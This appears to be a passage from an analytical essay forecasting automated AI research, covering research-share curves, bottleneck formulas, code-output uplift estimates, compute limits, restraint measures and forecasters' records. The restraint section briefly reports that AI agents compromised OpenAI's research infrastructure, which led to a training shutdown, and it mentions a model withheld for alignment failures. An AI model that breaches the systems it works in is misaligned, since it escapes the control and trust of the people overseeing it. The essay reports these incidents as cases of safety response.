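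Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached similar dates by extending Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd calculates that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates depend on the curve used to extend the index, which rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic (S-shaped) curve reaches 92% by February 2027.

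Neither curve measures AL5, since even at 100% people could still be choosing the questions and reviewing the answers. The AI Futures Project also treats research taste as the main limiting factor, according to Mowshowitz.

A related argument is that progress should speed up once agents learn general planning and error correction, because an agent that can handle projects lasting weeks should then be able to handle ones lasting months. A commenter on an article by Todd objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature alone can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line project.

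If automation is spreading, people should need to intervene less often even as tasks get longer. An early sign would be a sharp fall in how often OpenAI's researchers need to intervene in their agents' longer tasks, together with the first AL5 ratings for deciding what to study.

### Gains stop near the limits of grading

RL improves models at tasks that a grader can score. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, argues that the more verifiable a job is, the easier it is to automate. If progress remains limited to verifiable work, companies will have agents that can write and run almost any experiment but are poor at choosing which to run. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification, which help most where answers can be checked.

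Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to be building tests for it. In the first results from their project, CRUX, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

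This is good evidence that a gap exists, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. METR's November tests of judgement have the same limitation. *TASTE* compared successive models, but it was too small to establish whether the gap is growing.

Mathematics is the best evidence that models can learn good judgement about intermediate steps when a grader checks only whether the result is correct. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is worth taking, yet AI systems have solved well-known open problems. Pretraining research also has a final result to check, the loss, so models might learn to choose pretraining experiments well while remaining poor at deciding which safety problems matter. But each pretraining experiment costs far more than an attempt at a proof, so this learning would be slower.

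Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If reviewers still reject the papers after another year of rising benchmark scores, that would be the clearest early sign of a grading limit. A grader that worked for every kind of task would be evidence against such a limit. OpenAI was rumoured in summer 2025 to have one, called a "universal verifier", but The Decoder reported the following year that nothing concrete had come of the rumours.

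### The remaining work becomes the bottleneck

Agents could keep improving and still speed up research less than expected. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, that part takes 9% of the original time and the rest still takes 10%. The whole job takes 19%, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job could never go more than ten times as fast.

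| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When 90% of the work is automated, making the agents ten times faster again less than doubles the overall speed. Extending automation from 90% to 99% of the work raises the maximum speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold. A company whose agents are already fast therefore gains more from automating the hard tasks than from speeding up the easy ones. In the 5.3-fold case, the tenth of the work still done by people would take up more than half of the remaining time.

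The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of tasks, but researchers can change the mix. If writing code takes much less effort, they might write ten analysis scripts instead of discussing at length which one to write. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is over how much this helps.

### What eightfold code output implies

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate this from one published fact. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest model combines code with everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

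research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This researcher uplift is equivalent to everyone at the company doing everything 2.8 times as fast.

Kwa shows that the gain in researchers' output depends little on how easily code and other work can replace each other. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers move time to other work as coding gets faster, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time this freed would raise their output 2.75-fold. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI would have to make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and their output would rise 3.1-fold.

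The eightfold figure also rules out a completely fixed ratio of coding to other work. If every project needed equal time for each, researchers with instant coding could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Either researchers have found valuable new uses for code, or much of the new code adds little to research.

Kwa assumes mostly the former, and three assumptions carry the result:

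- **A new line of code is worth as much as an old one.** In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the range was wide. With that correction, and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 1.8–2.1.
- **Researchers use their time well.** People may write code because it has become fun, or build things they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.
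- **Coding took half of researchers' time.** If it took only a third, the simple formula gives exactly 2, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

Several of these could be wrong at once. If the new code is 1.8 times as wordy and half of the remaining increase has almost no value, useful code has risen only about 2.2-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.5.

But AI surely helps with some work besides code. A speed-up of 1.3 times there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An uplift above two is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without data on what the extra code was for.

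### When experiments need more chips

Faster researchers also need compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 and R&D compute^0.45, Kwa's 2.8-fold uplift speeds up overall research only about 1.8 times. With compute held fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress and a hundred times gives 12.6, so returns diminish sharply but have no ceiling. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year multiplies progress by about 1.6 a year, so an end to growth in chip supply would also remove a large part of the expected progress.

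The exponents are a rough guess, and nobody has tested them with a hundred times the labour. At that scale, compute might become a strict limit, as in the earlier formula. But METR tentatively thought Anthropic would not reach such a limit within a year.

Chip prices could be an early sign of whether progress will continue or stall. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. He treats rising prices as a possible sign of a coming takeoff, because companies will pay more for chips if AI workers can do more with them. But prices would also rise if a shortage was slowing research. If models improve faster as prices rise, the loop is still working, but slower improvement would suggest a bottleneck.

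Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned with bottlenecks outside AI companies. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask how institutions could test drugs faster without losing their purpose. Their argument doesn't imply that AI research itself will slow. An AI company can test a new training method on its own chips without a regulator's approval, so AI could transform AI research well before it transforms medicine.

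### Companies or governments restrain training

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some other work continued, but RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

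On August 7, early evidence suggested that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction than the previous one, limiting the model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, compute used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute used on other models rose by 17.2%.

The increase offset about 85% of the fall. For those percentages to be consistent, the other models must have been using about three times as much compute as Astra beforehand, so total compute use fell by only about 2%. The data cover one week at one company, but OpenAI's staff also described finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra.

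The shutdown of a shared service reduced RL overall, while the limit on one model mostly moved RL to other models. The limit may still have succeeded, since its purpose was to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, and experiments on weaker models may do less to advance the frontier. But some of those experiments could produce methods that OpenAI later uses on its strongest models. Limits on specific models are therefore likely to slow AI progress less than their effect on those models suggests.

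Some advocates of restraint want to control compute directly. In November the AI Futures Project published two proposals, one to pace AI by reallocating compute and one for companies to disclose how they allocate it, with verification. Its members favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

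The companies accept part of the reasoning. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear alignment research would not keep pace if other abilities accelerated rapidly.

Any company that stops alone can expect its competitors to continue. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. But it offered a cheaper model instead, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

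Government action has so far been mild. In autumn 2026, the heads of major technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, described as "morally binding". It allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which could make joint restraint easier, but it did not itself limit training.

By the time it reaches its threshold of twofold acceleration, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. These measures are meant to make continued progress safer, and they might slow it only slightly.

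An early sign of real restraint would be a lasting fall in a company's total R&D compute, or at least a lasting slowdown in its growth. An announcement that one model is on hold is much weaker evidence, because the company may be using the chips for another model.

### How forecasters have done so far

If forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, that might be a reason to favour the scenario in which automation spreads. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

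| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

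Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. Few people predicted the progress in mathematics either, though Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did in July 2025. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

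Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the spring he had estimated that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd calculated would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. Greenblatt's error may be smaller than this gap, though, because METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and if AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, AI's share amounts to a factor of about 1.4, just above Greenblatt's range. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration like that seen in 2026 at roughly 4%.

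Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks bold public predictions, had settled five predictions by mid-August, four of them as failures. Three of the four came from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. These fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect within six months tends to take six to 18. *AI 2027* looked extreme when it came out but has been fairly accurate by comparison, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in its scenario.

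### How much weight past underestimates deserve

The underestimates are less independent than they look in a long list, and are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of small ones. Todd says his early forecasts were too low largely because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Other forecasters probably faced the same uncertainty, and when the faster trend continued, many of their forecasts were too low as well.

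Forecasters can also correct such a mistake. Todd says his predictions became more accurate after he did so at the end of 2025. Anyone who now follows the faster trend and also adds extra progress because past forecasts were too cautious counts the same evidence twice.

Apart from revenue, the forecasters' misses were also mostly in work that graders can score. They expected little change in GDP and employment, and so far they have been right. Mathematics is the most relevant exception. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but the gap turned out to be small. That is a reason to be less confident that models will stall when they move from exercises to research. But the mathematical results could still be checked, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about whether AI can choose good research questions.

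Past underestimates therefore deserve a lot of weight in forecasts of verifiable work. Assuming that coding and mathematics will soon return to their slower pre-2024 pace would repeat the error Todd describes. The underestimates deserve much less weight in forecasts of AL5. An automated researcher in 2027 or 2028 is credible enough to plan for, but the case for that date has to rest on evidence about judgement and bottlenecks, because the forecasters' mistakes were mostly not about either.
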